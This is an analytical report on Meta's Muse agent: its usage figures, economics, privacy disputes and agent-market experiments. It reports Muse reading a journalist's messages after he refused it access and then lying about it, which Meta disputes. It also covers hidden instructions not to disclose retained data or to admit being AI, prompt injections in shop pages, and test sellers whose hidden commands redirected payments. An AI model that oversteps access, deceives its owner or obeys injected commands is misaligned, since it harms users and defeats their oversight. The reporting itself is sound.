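Bernstein and Morgan Stanley warned that Muse's first users may not be typical. They are early adopters, and many belong to the groups that bring in the most money on Meta's apps. Jake Behan of the fund company Direxion wrote that Meta "still has to prove" it can earn a meaningful amount from Muse, though he thought investors were willing to give Zuckerberg some credit. Melissa Otto, who leads research at a division of S&P Global, said before the results that investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns for shareholders.

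On the call, analysts asked mainly about the shortage of computing power and the difficulty of selling through agents, according to 东方财富网. In its summary of the answers, AI products may start to add revenue in 2027, but earning money from them on a large scale will take longer.

### What the early figures measure

Meta published several figures about Muse that are easy to mix up, because each one describes a different group of people.

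| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 million | People in the United States and Canada who had set up an agent | How many have stopped using it |
| About 25% | The share of those people who use it on any given day | How many use it at least once a month |
| Over 25% | Users who do some shopping with it | How many of them buy something |
| Over $200 | The average purchase, including travel | How often people buy |
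| Over 30% | Users who have connected at least one outside service | How many have connected email or a calendar |

About 2.5 million people were therefore using Muse on a typical day in October. WGAU's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026), a later version of Veiga's story, quotes Zuckerberg as saying that the 25% refers to "people who have set up Muse", so it excludes anyone who installed the app but didn't finish setting it up. No one's agent was more than about six weeks old, and many were only a few days old. New users tend to be curious, so the share could fall once fewer people are joining.

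Zuckerberg was comparing daily use and retention, the share of people who keep using a product, when he said Muse is at "more than twice the level that Threads started at". In 东方财富网's translation of the speech, the remark follows his sentences about those two measures. Osmonbekov quotes it directly after the number of accounts, which makes it look like a comparison of sign-ups. Muse is far behind Threads on sign-ups. Threads reached 100 million users in five days in July 2023, while Muse took more than 40 days to reach 10 million.

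Neither comparison is quite fair. Signing up for Threads was so quick that many people joined only to look around, which lowered its retention. Threads also opened in many countries at once, whereas Muse was available in two.

The number of people who shop with Muse depends on who counts as a user. MarketWatch wrote that more than a quarter of Muse users shop with it, but 金融界 wrote that more than a quarter of weekly users do. If half of the 10 million users use Muse each week, 金融界's version means about 1.25 million shoppers instead of 2.5 million. Some of these shoppers may only be comparing prices.

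The $200 average may also be well above the typical purchase, because it includes travel. Nine purchases of $100 and one $1,200 flight, for example, average $210. Zuckerberg's account of two other companies' experience does suggest that people were spending real money. He said Meta had to ask Stripe to raise its credit limits in the first week, but he did not say by how much, and Stripe declined to comment to Fortune. He also said that Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, had never seen another service's connections produce so much activity.

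The number of people who have connected an outside service may matter most for the network. Up to seven in ten users appear not to have given Muse access to an email account, a calendar or anything else outside Meta. Without that access, an agent can search for a coat, but it cannot tell a friend's agent which evenings its owner is free. If about 3 million of the 10 million agents have a connection, the network Zuckerberg wants would start much smaller than the number of accounts suggests. That share could rise quickly, because the number of services people can connect has doubled since September's Connect conference.

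The best independent figures come from Sensor Tower, which estimates app downloads and use. According to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026), Americans downloaded Muse 10.2 million times within 40 days of its release, and only 11 other apps have passed 10 million that fast. Seven-day retention was 30%, which usually means three in ten people opened the app a week after installing it. This is reasonably consistent with Meta's own figure of 25%, since retention normally declines with time.

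Sensor Tower also found that Meta had promoted Muse heavily, spending an estimated 23% of its advertising money on it in September and 39% in the first part of October. Muse rose from 73rd to 21st among American brands by the number of times people saw its adverts. Some of the 10 million would have come without the adverts, but no published figure shows how many. The retention figures are better evidence that people like Muse, because an advert can persuade someone to install an app but does little to make them open it a week later.

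### How Muse would earn money

The transaction fee on sales would be Muse's main source of income. JPMorgan expects that Meta may also charge businesses for other results, perhaps a fixed amount for each booked appointment. Heavy users already pay for subscriptions, and Zuckerberg expects business owners and companies that use Muse for work to do the same. Users could also let Muse improve the posts and adverts they see in Meta's other apps, which would raise Meta's advertising income indirectly.

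Zuckerberg set a high target when he forecast that Muse will bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps, which already bring in "several hundreds of dollars annually" for each American user. He based the forecast on how much people already buy through Muse, and said the target would take time to reach.

Meta's yearly fee income per person would be its fee rate multiplied by what that person spends through Muse. Meta has not disclosed a rate. If it charged 5%, each person would have to spend $6,000 a year for Meta to earn $300, whether on 30 coats at $200 each or 120 grocery deliveries at $50 each. At 2%, each person would have to spend $15,000, and at 10%, $3,000.

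That is the average for all users, including those who never shop. If only a quarter of users buy anything, each buyer would have to spend $24,000 a year to bring the average to $300. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions, none of which comes from Meta.

| Assumed behaviour | Users who buy | Orders per buyer each month | Average order | Fee | Fees per user each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
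| Occasional purchases, low fee | 25% | 1 | $200 | 2% | $12 |
| Occasional purchases | 25% | 1 | $200 | 5% | $30 |
| Regular household shopping | 50% | 4 | $80 | 5% | $96 |
| The main way people shop online | 75% | 6 | $80 | 8% | $346 |

The second row is probably closest to how people use Muse today. With 10 million users it would bring in $300 million a year, or about 0.1% of Meta's current revenue. To reach several hundred dollars per person, Muse has to become the usual way to buy ordinary things, and businesses have to accept a fairly high fee. Muse could become the usual way to shop, since people who trust it with a flight may later trust it with groceries. Getting businesses to accept the fee is harder, because a grocer earns much less on each order than a hotel does and has less to share with Meta.

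Subscriptions would help but could not close the gap alone. If 5% of users paid $20 a month and another 1% paid $100, Meta's average revenue per user would rise by $24 a year. Even if every user paid $20 a month, Meta would earn $240 a year from each.

Some of the income would also replace money that Meta already receives. If a shop now spends $8 on Instagram adverts for each $200 order, and instead pays a $10 fee when Muse brings the same customer, Meta gains only $2. People who send an agent to shop may also spend less time looking at adverts. Khan expects the opposite, that agents will increase the time people spend on Meta's services. That seems plausible for an agent inside WhatsApp that its owner talks to several times a day, but less so for one that works without the owner using the phone.

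Meta risks losing the most advertising income per person from Muse's current users because, as JPMorgan noted, they already bring in more than the average person on its apps. To judge whether Muse pays, investors would need to compare how much a person brings in across all of Meta's products before and after setting up an agent.

### What Muse costs to run

Serving one more user costs a social network very little, but an agent uses computing power every time it reads a page or plans a step. Meta has not published what this costs. It charges companies $2 per million tokens for Meta Business Agent, which gives a rough idea, but that is a selling price, and Muse may cost Meta more or less.

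If Muse took 40 steps to buy a coat and processed 20,000 tokens at each step, it would use 800,000 tokens, worth $1.60 at the business price. A $10 fee would easily cover that, but it would also have to pay for work that doesn't lead to a sale, such as sorting email, comparing prices and regularly checking on the user's goals. Revenue of $30 a year from a user would cover 15 million tokens, or about one 40-step errand every three weeks. At launch, Meta gave free users up to 100 million tokens a week, enough for 125 such errands.

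If Muse becomes ten times more efficient within a year, as Zuckerberg expects, the same $30 would pay for three or four errands a week, which may be all that many people need. He said the gain would let Muse make a profit "once the revenue lines are at scale", WGAU reported. Muse needs the revenue as well as the efficiency, because even cheaper errands lose money if nobody pays for them.

There is some evidence that Meta can cut costs this quickly. Morgan Stanley pointed out that Meta had switched its systems for analysing posts and adverts to Muse models, cutting the cost per item by more than 80%, at least a fivefold gain. Zuckerberg also said that Meta would soon release a smaller model about as capable as Muse Wonder. But analysing a post is a short task that hardly varies, while an agent's tasks vary and can take hours. Morgan Stanley thinks the tenfold gain would let Meta serve hundreds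 of millions of people more cheaply, but said that Meta still has to demonstrate that gain.

Cheaper computing may also lead people to use more of it. Zuckerberg reported that Muse Wonder, the stronger model from October, had already increased use and retention. If each person gave Muse three times as much work, a tenfold gain in efficiency would cut the cost per person by 70% rather than 90%.

Meta also gives up income when it serves free Muse users, because for now it earns less from those who buy nothing than it would from renting out the same computing power. In July Zuckerberg said there was "just nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", PYMNTS reported. Other companies were offering to pay a premium for Meta's capacity, but he preferred to use it for Meta's own products because he expected higher margins from them.

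For this reason JPMorgan expects Meta to start charging for Muse earlier than it did for its other products. Meta usually lets a new service grow for years before trying to make money from it, which it can afford when each user costs little. It may have to charge for Muse while the network is still small and businesses have little reason to join, and the fees may keep some of them out.

### Why cost slows the worldwide launch

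According to 东方财富网's summary of the call, Meta had not yet released Muse worldwide because it uses a lot of computing power. The delay makes sense because an errand costs about the same in every country, while the income from it varies. Meta's apps brought in $64.2 billion in the third quarter from 3.64 billion daily users, an annual rate of about $70 per user. Americans bring in several hundred dollars each, so most users elsewhere bring in less than $70.

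Fees would differ in the same way. If a quarter of users made one purchase a month but the average order was $50 instead of $200, a 5% fee would bring in $7.50 per user each year, a quarter of the American amount. At the business price for tokens, that would pay for fewer than five 40-step errands a year, or nearly one a week after a tenfold gain.

Meta's choice of North America and Europe for the first releases fits this explanation, because many people there can afford subscriptions and expensive purchases. India and Brazil have far more WhatsApp users than Canada but are still waiting for a release. Languages, payment systems and local laws could also explain the choice. If cost is the main reason, poorer countries, which the network needs in order to reach billions of people, will have to wait until an errand costs much less.

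### Who pays until then

Meta's main business is very profitable and is to fund Muse's expansion for now. Without a one-off legal charge of almost $10 billion, Meta would have made an operating profit of $22.9 billion in the third quarter, 11% more than a year earlier. But it spent $34.9 billion on data centres, servers and similar assets, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier.

As a result, free cash flow, the money left from running the business after capital spending, was negative $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion in the same quarter of 2025. MarketWatch reported that it had not been negative since 2012. Meta held $82.4 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, enough to cover a quarterly shortfall of that size for almost ten years. It also had $83.7 billion of debt, and the New Mexico penalty would take almost a third of the cash if Meta lost its appeal.

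Investors worry more about how far the spending will rise. Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, about twice the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025. It raised the lower end of that range from $125 billion to $130 billion in July, and has since raised it to $135 billion.

Muse does not have to earn all of this back, because the same machines also run Meta's adverts, recommendations and services for companies. Meta doesn't publish how much of the spending is for Muse. If it were a fifth of $140 billion, or $28 billion, and the equipment lasted five years, Muse would have to bring in $5.6 billion a year to pay for 2026's equipment, before electricity and staff. That would take 187 million users at $30 each per year, or 58 million at $96. Equipment bought in later years would add to the amount Muse has to earn.

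The optimists' best argument is that Meta can use the equipment for something else if Muse does poorly. Zuckerberg said he could not predict which of Meta's AI businesses would grow fastest but thought at least some would do better than expected. Khan says Meta could earn money from AI in four ways: adverts, services for companies, fees on agents' sales, and renting spare computing power to other AI laboratories. Having several possible sources of income makes the spending much safer than if it depended on Muse alone.

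The protection is weaker if all four disappoint together. Otto expects technology companies' spending on such infrastructure to grow from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. If that spending produced more computing capacity than customers wanted, Meta would be trying to rent out its spare machines at the same time as other companies, and for much less than the premium it was offered in July.

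Meta has also prepared a way to raise money by selling shares. It plans a January 2027 issue that will give shareholders one new Class C share for every share they own. The new shares carry no votes, so Meta could later sell more of them without reducing Zuckerberg's control. It says it may use them to raise capital, pay employees or buy companies, but has no specific plan to raise money yet. Bernstein called the size of the possible funding gap one of the main uncertainties for the share price, and Brent Thill, an analyst at Jefferies, expects investors to keep asking how Meta will fund its plans. Meta said it would continue to invest aggressively but gave no figure for capital spending in 2027, so investors cannot yet estimate how many new shares it might have to sell.

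## What critics fear about privacy, trust and Meta's power

Most of the named criticism came before the network plan. In August, critics derided Zuckerberg's essay as fantastical, according to the Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. After Muse launched in September, they turned to the agent and the personal data it holds. Zuckerberg announced the network on 21 October, but critics have mostly kept discussing the single agent. For example, Manga (2026) raised privacy concerns in *Could Meta Muse change How You Use AI?* when Muse reached Britain in November. A network would make several of these objections more serious, because agents would pass on information that they now mostly store.

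### What Muse records about people

Muse will show its written instructions to any user who asks. InternetUA's *Досьє на кожного* (2026) ("A dossier on everyone") reported that Karan Joshi, an independent researcher, and The Future Society, an AI policy group, studied the instructions this way. Meta instructs Muse to keep a page on every person in its owner's life. A page can include the person's job, home town and birthday, past conflicts with the owner, and ideas for growing closer, such as a reason to call. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) reported that Muse updates these pages every hour.

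TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) found that Muse tries to infer goals its owner has never mentioned and records which reminders work. An example in the agent's instructions describes a user who responds better to short nudges after 10pm.

Critics object that a Muse user's sister never agreed to let a company's computer keep notes on her, even if a good human assistant would also remember that she is moving house in May. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family*, and Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, both warned about the privacy of people who don't use Muse. If each of the 10 million agents kept one page on each of 30 people, Meta's computers would hold 300 million pages. Some of those pages could be about children, although only adults can use Muse. TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's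 cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* reported that child-safety experts were alarmed about the agent.

Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. It replied that Muse remembers "information about others that you choose to share" and that each person stays in control of their own Muse. This addresses the owner's concerns but not the sister's, because she has no control over her brother's agent. European law gives people rights over data about them even when someone else supplied it, so regulators may examine this objection now that Muse is opening in the EU.

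The owner's control also has limits. When an owner tells Muse to forget a fact, the message that contained it may remain in the chat, and Meta instructs Muse not to mention this. This damages trust more than anything else TIME found. Leaving the old message in place may be reasonable, but Meta has no good reason to tell Muse not to mention it.

Some information also leaves the owner's virtual computer. Muse agents record "shared lessons", such as when reminders work best, and remove names before Meta uses them to improve the product. Meta told TIME that the agents don't pass lessons directly to one another. A lesson about reminders is harmless, but a detailed one about a judge in a small town could identify the judge even without a name. Meta also trains its models on people's use of Muse unless they turn this off, though it says it cleans the data first. Privacy advocates called training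 by default a red flag, according to Zetik's *Meta's Muse Draws Privacy Criticism After 900,000 Downloads in 1 Week* (2026), which summarised a test by WIRED.

Meta deserves some credit because critics learned much of this from files that it deliberately lets users open. Most users will never read them, but a few researchers can do so on everyone's behalf.

### How Meta protects the data

In the interview that 龙 translated, Zuckerberg compared each person's Muse Secure VM to a private computer under their desk. If an attacker tricks one person's agent into searching for secrets, the agent should find only that person's data. But this separation doesn't limit what Muse does with its owner's data.

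Passwords and card details go into a separate store. Muse can have the store fill in a password on a login page but can't read it, so a fake shop can't persuade Muse to reveal it. But the store can't prevent misuse of an account that Muse has already opened, such as forwarding emails from an inbox.

Sentinel, the program that checks everything before it leaves the virtual computer, should catch that. Zuckerberg told Sources that Sentinel also flags possible prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or email to take over an agent. For example, a shop's page might contain invisible text asking agents for their owner's bank balance. Sentinel could block the reply, because a shop doesn't need that information to make a sale. A dishonest request for a phone number would be harder to catch, because honest shops ask for phone numbers too. Meta (2026) describes Sentinel as an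 agent as well, so it may also make mistakes.

Outsiders have found security problems in Muse's Mac app. Patrick Wardle, who co-founded a nonprofit for Mac security, warned that the access Muse needs "can let local malware/attackers invisibly hijack" someone's digital life, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). He advised people not to install it. A secure computer in the cloud can't prevent an attack that starts on the owner's machine. By early October, Meta had fixed a flaw that let malicious software on a Mac take over Muse and use its permissions, according to InternetUA.

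The journalist Jason Aten reported that Muse had read and copied his private messages after he refused it access. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* added that the agent then lied about what it was doing. Meta disputes this, saying Muse can read messages on a Mac only if the owner gives it access to the whole disk and turns the feature on. Aten may have allowed more than he realised, or the controls may have failed; the public accounts don't show which. Either would support the warning in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* that agents with wide access may behave unexpectedly.

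These findings concern Muse's instructions and its Mac app. They don't show whether an attacker could get from one person's virtual computer into another's, or get past Sentinel. Agents in a network would receive messages from strangers' agents all day, so independent tests of both defenses would be more useful than Meta's statements about the design.

### The version that Meta could not read

The safeguards so far protect users' data better from strangers than from Meta. Company policy forbids looking inside a person's virtual computer, but Meta's David Singleton acknowledged that the company technically can, SiliconANGLE reported. A court order, a dishonest employee or a new policy could therefore expose the data.

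Meta promised to close this gap by the end of 2026 with Muse Confidential VM, which was still unavailable when TIME reported on Muse in October. It would run in a trusted execution environment, hardware that hides data even from the company operating the computer. Only the owner would hold the key. Zuckerberg told Sources that he had helped recruit Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the encrypted messaging app Signal, to work on it. Marlinspike's involvement is a good sign, because he has built private messaging that people in dangerous situations rely on.

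The design is difficult because Muse has to keep working while its owner sleeps. The AI model can't plan a trip from encrypted text, so the data has to be readable inside the protected hardware. The model is almost certainly too large to run on each person's virtual computer, so Meta must also protect the servers that run it. Owners also need a way to check that those machines are running the software Meta promised. Once Muse sends a fact to a shop or a friend, Meta's encryption can't undo the disclosure.

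Zuckerberg described the confidential version as being for "those who want it", so most people will probably keep the ordinary one. Walsh (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network*, noted that Meta removed end-to-end encryption from Instagram's private messages in May 2026. Meta said too few people wanted the feature, which it had never turned on by default. Walsh argued that Meta could have waited to launch Muse until the encryption was ready. Meta also has a reason to prefer the ordinary version, because it can't improve its models with conversations it can't read.

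### A restaurant booking with a secret

Muse also has to decide what to tell other people, and encryption can't help with that. Four weeks before he announced the network, Zuckerberg gave the example of a restaurant booking by someone who is pregnant or has an allergy.

Suppose a woman is ten weeks pregnant, has told almost nobody, and is allergic to nuts. Muse should tell the restaurant about the allergy, because hiding a serious one is dangerous, but it doesn't need to mention the pregnancy. It can check the menu for raw fish and unpasteurised cheese without asking the restaurant. If the menu is unclear, a question about the cheese might reveal the pregnancy, so Muse could ask for a full list of ingredients instead. A mistake here would be hard for Sentinel to catch, because she has allowed Muse to write to restaurants and a message about cheese looks like any other.

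When Muse phones a restaurant to book a table, a human contractor may place the call and learn any private details the restaurant needs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, reported that Meta's own staff had raised privacy concerns about the contractors who placed some of Muse's calls.

In the planned network, the restaurant might have its own agent. It could ask every guest about their diet, whether they are celebrating something and whether they want wine. Each question is reasonable, but a guest who avoids wine, raw fish and soft cheese has probably revealed that she is pregnant. An employee on a busy evening would rarely ask all this, whereas an agent can ask it for every booking and keep the answers.

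Her friends' agents are harder to guard against. One friend's Muse may have noted on her page that she recently stopped drinking. When the four agents plan a dinner, that Muse might suggest a place with good alcohol-free drinks and explain why, revealing her secret to the group even though her own Muse kept it. Training each agent to protect its owner is therefore not enough, since agents in a network would also have to protect the people in one another's notes.

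Even rare privacy mistakes would add up, and the owner couldn't undo them the way they can cancel a wrong booking. Suppose Muse sends 200 messages a year in which it has something to keep private. If it gets 99% of them right, it would reveal something twice a year on average. At 99.9%, it would do so about once every five years.

### Whether Muse's data can reach adverts

At the launch, Meta promised that Muse does not share people's conversations, or the data on their virtual computers, with Meta's advertising systems. Muse also carries no adverts, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. But until the confidential version arrives, Constantin wrote, the promise is "a policy rather than a property of the system". Meta could therefore change the policy and use the data for advertising.

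On 21 October, Zuckerberg told investors that users may connect Muse to Meta's other apps to personalise the posts and adverts they see there. The launch promise makes no exception for users who agree to this. Both statements can be true only if Muse helps to choose adverts without handing over conversations or stored data, and Meta has not explained how that would work. If Muse does hand them over once a user agrees, the promise now covers only users who have not agreed.

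Even the stricter arrangement would reveal a lot. Suppose the pregnant woman's Muse asks Instagram to show her more maternity clothes. Meta's advertising systems would then learn the fact she most wanted to keep private, even without receiving any of her conversations. Most people would feel that Meta had broken its promise, even if it had kept to the exact wording.

Purchases could pass information to the advertising systems even without such a connection. Many shops already report sales to Meta so it can measure whether adverts work. A shop could report a pram that Muse bought just as it reports one that a person bought. The launch promise wouldn't cover this, because the data would come from the shop. Zetik noted that critics expect Muse to be able to shape adverts indirectly.

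Critics who worry that the policy will change can point to a precedent. Meta introduced AI features across its apps in September 2023. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's chats with Meta AI, the older assistant, to select posts and adverts. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, reported in *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta’s Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data* (2025) that 36 groups had asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to stop this. In a letter to the FTC, EPIC (2025) argued that chats are more sensitive than ordinary browsing data because people talk to an assistant about their relationships, politics and mental health. The argument applies even more strongly to Muse, which can also read email and bank accounts.

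The letter also shows why Meta's promise about Muse has some legal force. An FTC order forbids Meta from misrepresenting how private it keeps people's information. If Meta fed Muse conversations into its advertising systems while the promise stood, the FTC could act, but its case would be weaker if Meta first announced a change and users clicked to accept it.

### Whom Muse serves when sellers pay Meta

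Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, argued that digital butlers, if they work, will stand between people and everything they buy, and saw a possible conflict of interest in Muse. In EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, the lawyer Calli Schroeder warned that the word "agent" can mislead because it suggests a duty to act in the user's best interest, which today's AI agents don't have. A client whose lawyer took money from the other side can complain to a court or a professional body, but no comparable rules exist for AI agents.

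Zuckerberg told Sources that Meta would take "a very small cut" of each transaction, and that Muse would pay for itself by making and saving people money. That could well be true on average, but Muse could still give bad advice in particular cases.

How serious the conflict becomes depends on how Meta sets its transaction fees. Suppose one shop sells a coat for $190 and pays Meta nothing, while another sells the same coat for $200 and pays Meta 5%. If Muse chooses the more expensive coat, the buyer pays $10 more and Meta earns $10. If both shops paid 5%, Meta would earn only 50 cents more from the more expensive coat. A single rate for every seller would therefore remove most of the incentive to favour one shop over another. Meta would still earn more when people buy something, since it collects no fee when Muse suggests that they repair their old coat.

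Muse could start pushing people to buy things even if Meta never told it to favour paying shops. If Meta judged new versions of Muse partly by how many sales they completed, the versions that pushed people towards buying would do better and Meta would keep them. The notes on when each owner responds to nudges would help Muse sell, because a 10pm reminder that can get someone to bed on time can also get them to buy a coat.

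Zuckerberg argues that people would abandon a disloyal agent, but someone who pays $10 too much for a coat usually never finds out. Meta could answer the objection much better by publishing its fees and letting outsiders compare Muse's choices with the cheapest offers available.

Critics also worry about how Muse wins people's trust. Zetik reported that in WIRED's test, Muse repeatedly pushed users to connect their email, bank accounts and documents, though it does need some of this access to be useful. TIME found that Meta also tells Muse "You are becoming someone" and instructs it never to call itself AI when it speaks aloud. People who think of Muse as a friend may be slower to ask who pays for its recommendations.

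### Meta's record

ABC News reported that Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant, wrote "I would not trust Meta with this level of access", citing what Jarrow called the company's problematic history with user data. Walsh cited the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a company collected millions of Facebook profiles without consent and used them for political profiling. Meta later faced billions of dollars in fines for misleading people about how it used their data. The New Mexico penalty that Meta plans to appeal also came from a privacy case.

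Zuckerberg responds that Meta designed Muse for privacy from the beginning. The separate virtual computers and the password store support his claim, as they are real safeguards that many agents lack. But people currently have to take Meta's word about adverts, staff access and how it cleans training data, and its record matters most in these areas. That record will matter less if the confidential version works and outsiders can verify it.

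Meta's largest recent settlement concerned children's wellbeing, not privacy. In August 2026 it agreed to pay $18 billion to settle with 48 American states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health, Veiga reported. Meta also agreed to keep children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook and to put teenagers in accounts suited to their age. The agreement led to the charge of almost $10 billion in Meta's third-quarter results. The case is weak evidence about how Meta will treat an adult's emails, but it is more relevant to a product that studies which nudges work on each person, because the states objected to how Meta's products affect their users.

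Regulators have moved more slowly than the critics. British regulators advise users to start with Muse's most limited mode, which helps careful users but doesn't stop their friends' agents from keeping pages on them.

### Whether one company's network spreads power

Zuckerberg answers critics who fear powerful AI by arguing for a balance of power. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* quotes him as saying he is "much more worried about a small number of labs or people" controlling such AI.

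Two critics had challenged different parts of that argument in August. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, doubted that anyone could control superintelligence. He pointed to at least three cases in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies, and called for governments to pause the development of advanced AI. If Aguirre is right, giving everyone a superintelligent agent would spread the danger as well as the power. Matt Lane, the Fight for the Future lawyer, wanted "as much competition as possible" instead of everyone using Meta's systems.

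Lane's objection applies even more to the October plan. Muse could give an ordinary person power against an insurer or an airline. But Meta writes the instructions for every Muse, trains the model and decides what Sentinel blocks, so it could change how all of them behave in a single evening. If a billion people had human assistants, no single employer could give all those assistants a new order.

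If both sides of a dispute used a Muse as the superintelligent lawyer Zuckerberg describes, Meta would supply both lawyers. Human law firms have to follow strict rules when they represent two sides of a dispute, and they often have to refuse. Commerce on the network could raise a similar problem. When a customer's Muse bargains with a shop that uses Meta Business Agent, Meta supplies both negotiators. It charges the shop for its agent's replies and plans to charge a fee on the sale.

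People can limit Meta's power by leaving, and Meta has made that easier by letting Muse users ask for a copy of their files. Someone could take years of notes and preferences to a rival agent. But if their friends' Muses deal only with other Muses, the rival agent couldn't coordinate with them on plans such as dinner.

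## What experiments with interacting agents have found

Zuckerberg's plan assumes that agents dealing with one another will get good results for their owners. Since 2025 researchers have tested this assumption, mostly in simulated markets and once with real belongings. None of the larger studies used Muse or the models that run it, so their exact figures don't apply to Meta's product, but they can reveal weaknesses that Meta should check for.

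### Good deals with nobody watching

The best evidence for the plan comes from *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market for second-hand goods that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ran among 69 of its employees. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person then had an agent with $100 to spend. The agents wrote listings, haggled in ordinary language, and agreed to deals without checking with their owners.

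The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods. On average, participants considered the deals fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent arranged for its owner's colleague to spend a day with the owner's dog for free, the closest any of these studies came to friends' agents planning a dinner. The people went through with it, although one of the agents had made up a story about moving house.

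This was an easy test because the participants were volunteers at an AI company trading with colleagues, and they had little reason to cheat each other over items like a bag of ping-pong balls. The agents made some mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, one bought its owner the same snowboard he already had.

Finding the right seller among hundreds of strangers is harder. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Agents ordered Mexican food or hired contractors, using models that included GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each customer had a list of requirements, such as a certain dish at a restaurant with live music. The researchers scored each purchase with this formula:

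U = V × F − P

V is what the order is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice its average price. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price paid. An order that usually costs $20 is therefore worth $40, and an agent that gets it for $18 scores $22. If the agent pays $18 at a restaurant without the required live music, it scores −$18.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total. With an ordinary keyword search, the main commercial models still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. That rule ignored features such as live music, which an agent could ask about. These results support the business half of Zuckerberg's plan.

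Small shops might not share the benefit. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compared agents with people who had played the same trading game. The agents took part more often but concentrated their business on far fewer sellers.

### More choice and the first offer

An agent can look at far more sellers than a person can, but the agents made worse choices when they were shown more sellers. Bansal and colleagues found that when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They had set GPT-5 to do as little reasoning as possible, so its result probably understates what it could do. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

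The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. Replying quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, more than anything else the researchers measured.

Suppose many shops sell the same coat at prices spread evenly between $180 and $220, and their replies arrive in random order. An agent that takes the first offer pays $200 on average. If it waits for three offers and takes the cheapest, it pays an average of $190, and with ten offers it pays about $184. If most customers' agents took the first offer, shops would gain more from replying faster than from cutting prices.

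The planned network could make Muse more prone to this mistake. Muse now mostly compares what it finds on websites, and the better models in the Microsoft study showed little preference for businesses at the top of a list. But Meta wants businesses' agents to send Muse offers instead, and every model in the study favoured the first offer it received.

Later work suggests the order of options still matters. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shoppers strongly favour whatever comes first. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, treats overcoming this bias as a precondition for measuring a model's real preferences. Meta could reduce the problem without a better model by having ordinary software collect offers for a minute and shuffle them before passing any to Muse.

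### When one side has the better agent

When two agents negotiate a price, the stronger one can gain money at the weaker one's expense. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products, from electronics to property. The buyer's agent had a budget, and only the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost. They then compared unevenly matched pairs with a pair in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators.

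Buyers with a weaker model paid up to about 2% more, or $4 on a $200 coat, while sellers with a weaker model took in 9.5% less on average and 14% less in the worst case. The seller's choice of model also affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Switching the buyer's model changed the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points against the weakest seller, while switching the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points against the weakest buyer. The discount Muse gets for its owner may therefore depend more on the shop's agent than on Muse.

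Anthropic found a similar gap with real belongings. It secretly ran extra versions of its market in which each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so these were differences of 12% to 13%. One broken folding bike sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, with the same buyer and seller.

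People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in another, 11 preferred the results Haiku got them. Zuckerberg argues that people would abandon an agent that served them badly, but many of these people couldn't tell which agent had done better even when they saw the results side by side.

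Two friends who both use Muse will probably have similar models. But a large retailer could pay for a stronger agent than its customers have, and Meta could reserve its best models for subscribers. People may not be able to make up for a weaker agent with better instructions, because participants who told Claude to haggle hard got no significant benefit. That result may not hold everywhere, since *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Imas and colleagues in which outcomes varied substantially with the person who delegated the task.

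### Sellers who mislead and agents that overpromise

Businesses can also try to win customers by misleading the customers' agents. In the Microsoft market, Bansal and colleagues added fake awards, invented reviews and hidden commands to some businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to mislead, and hidden commands often led them to send every payment to the dishonest business.

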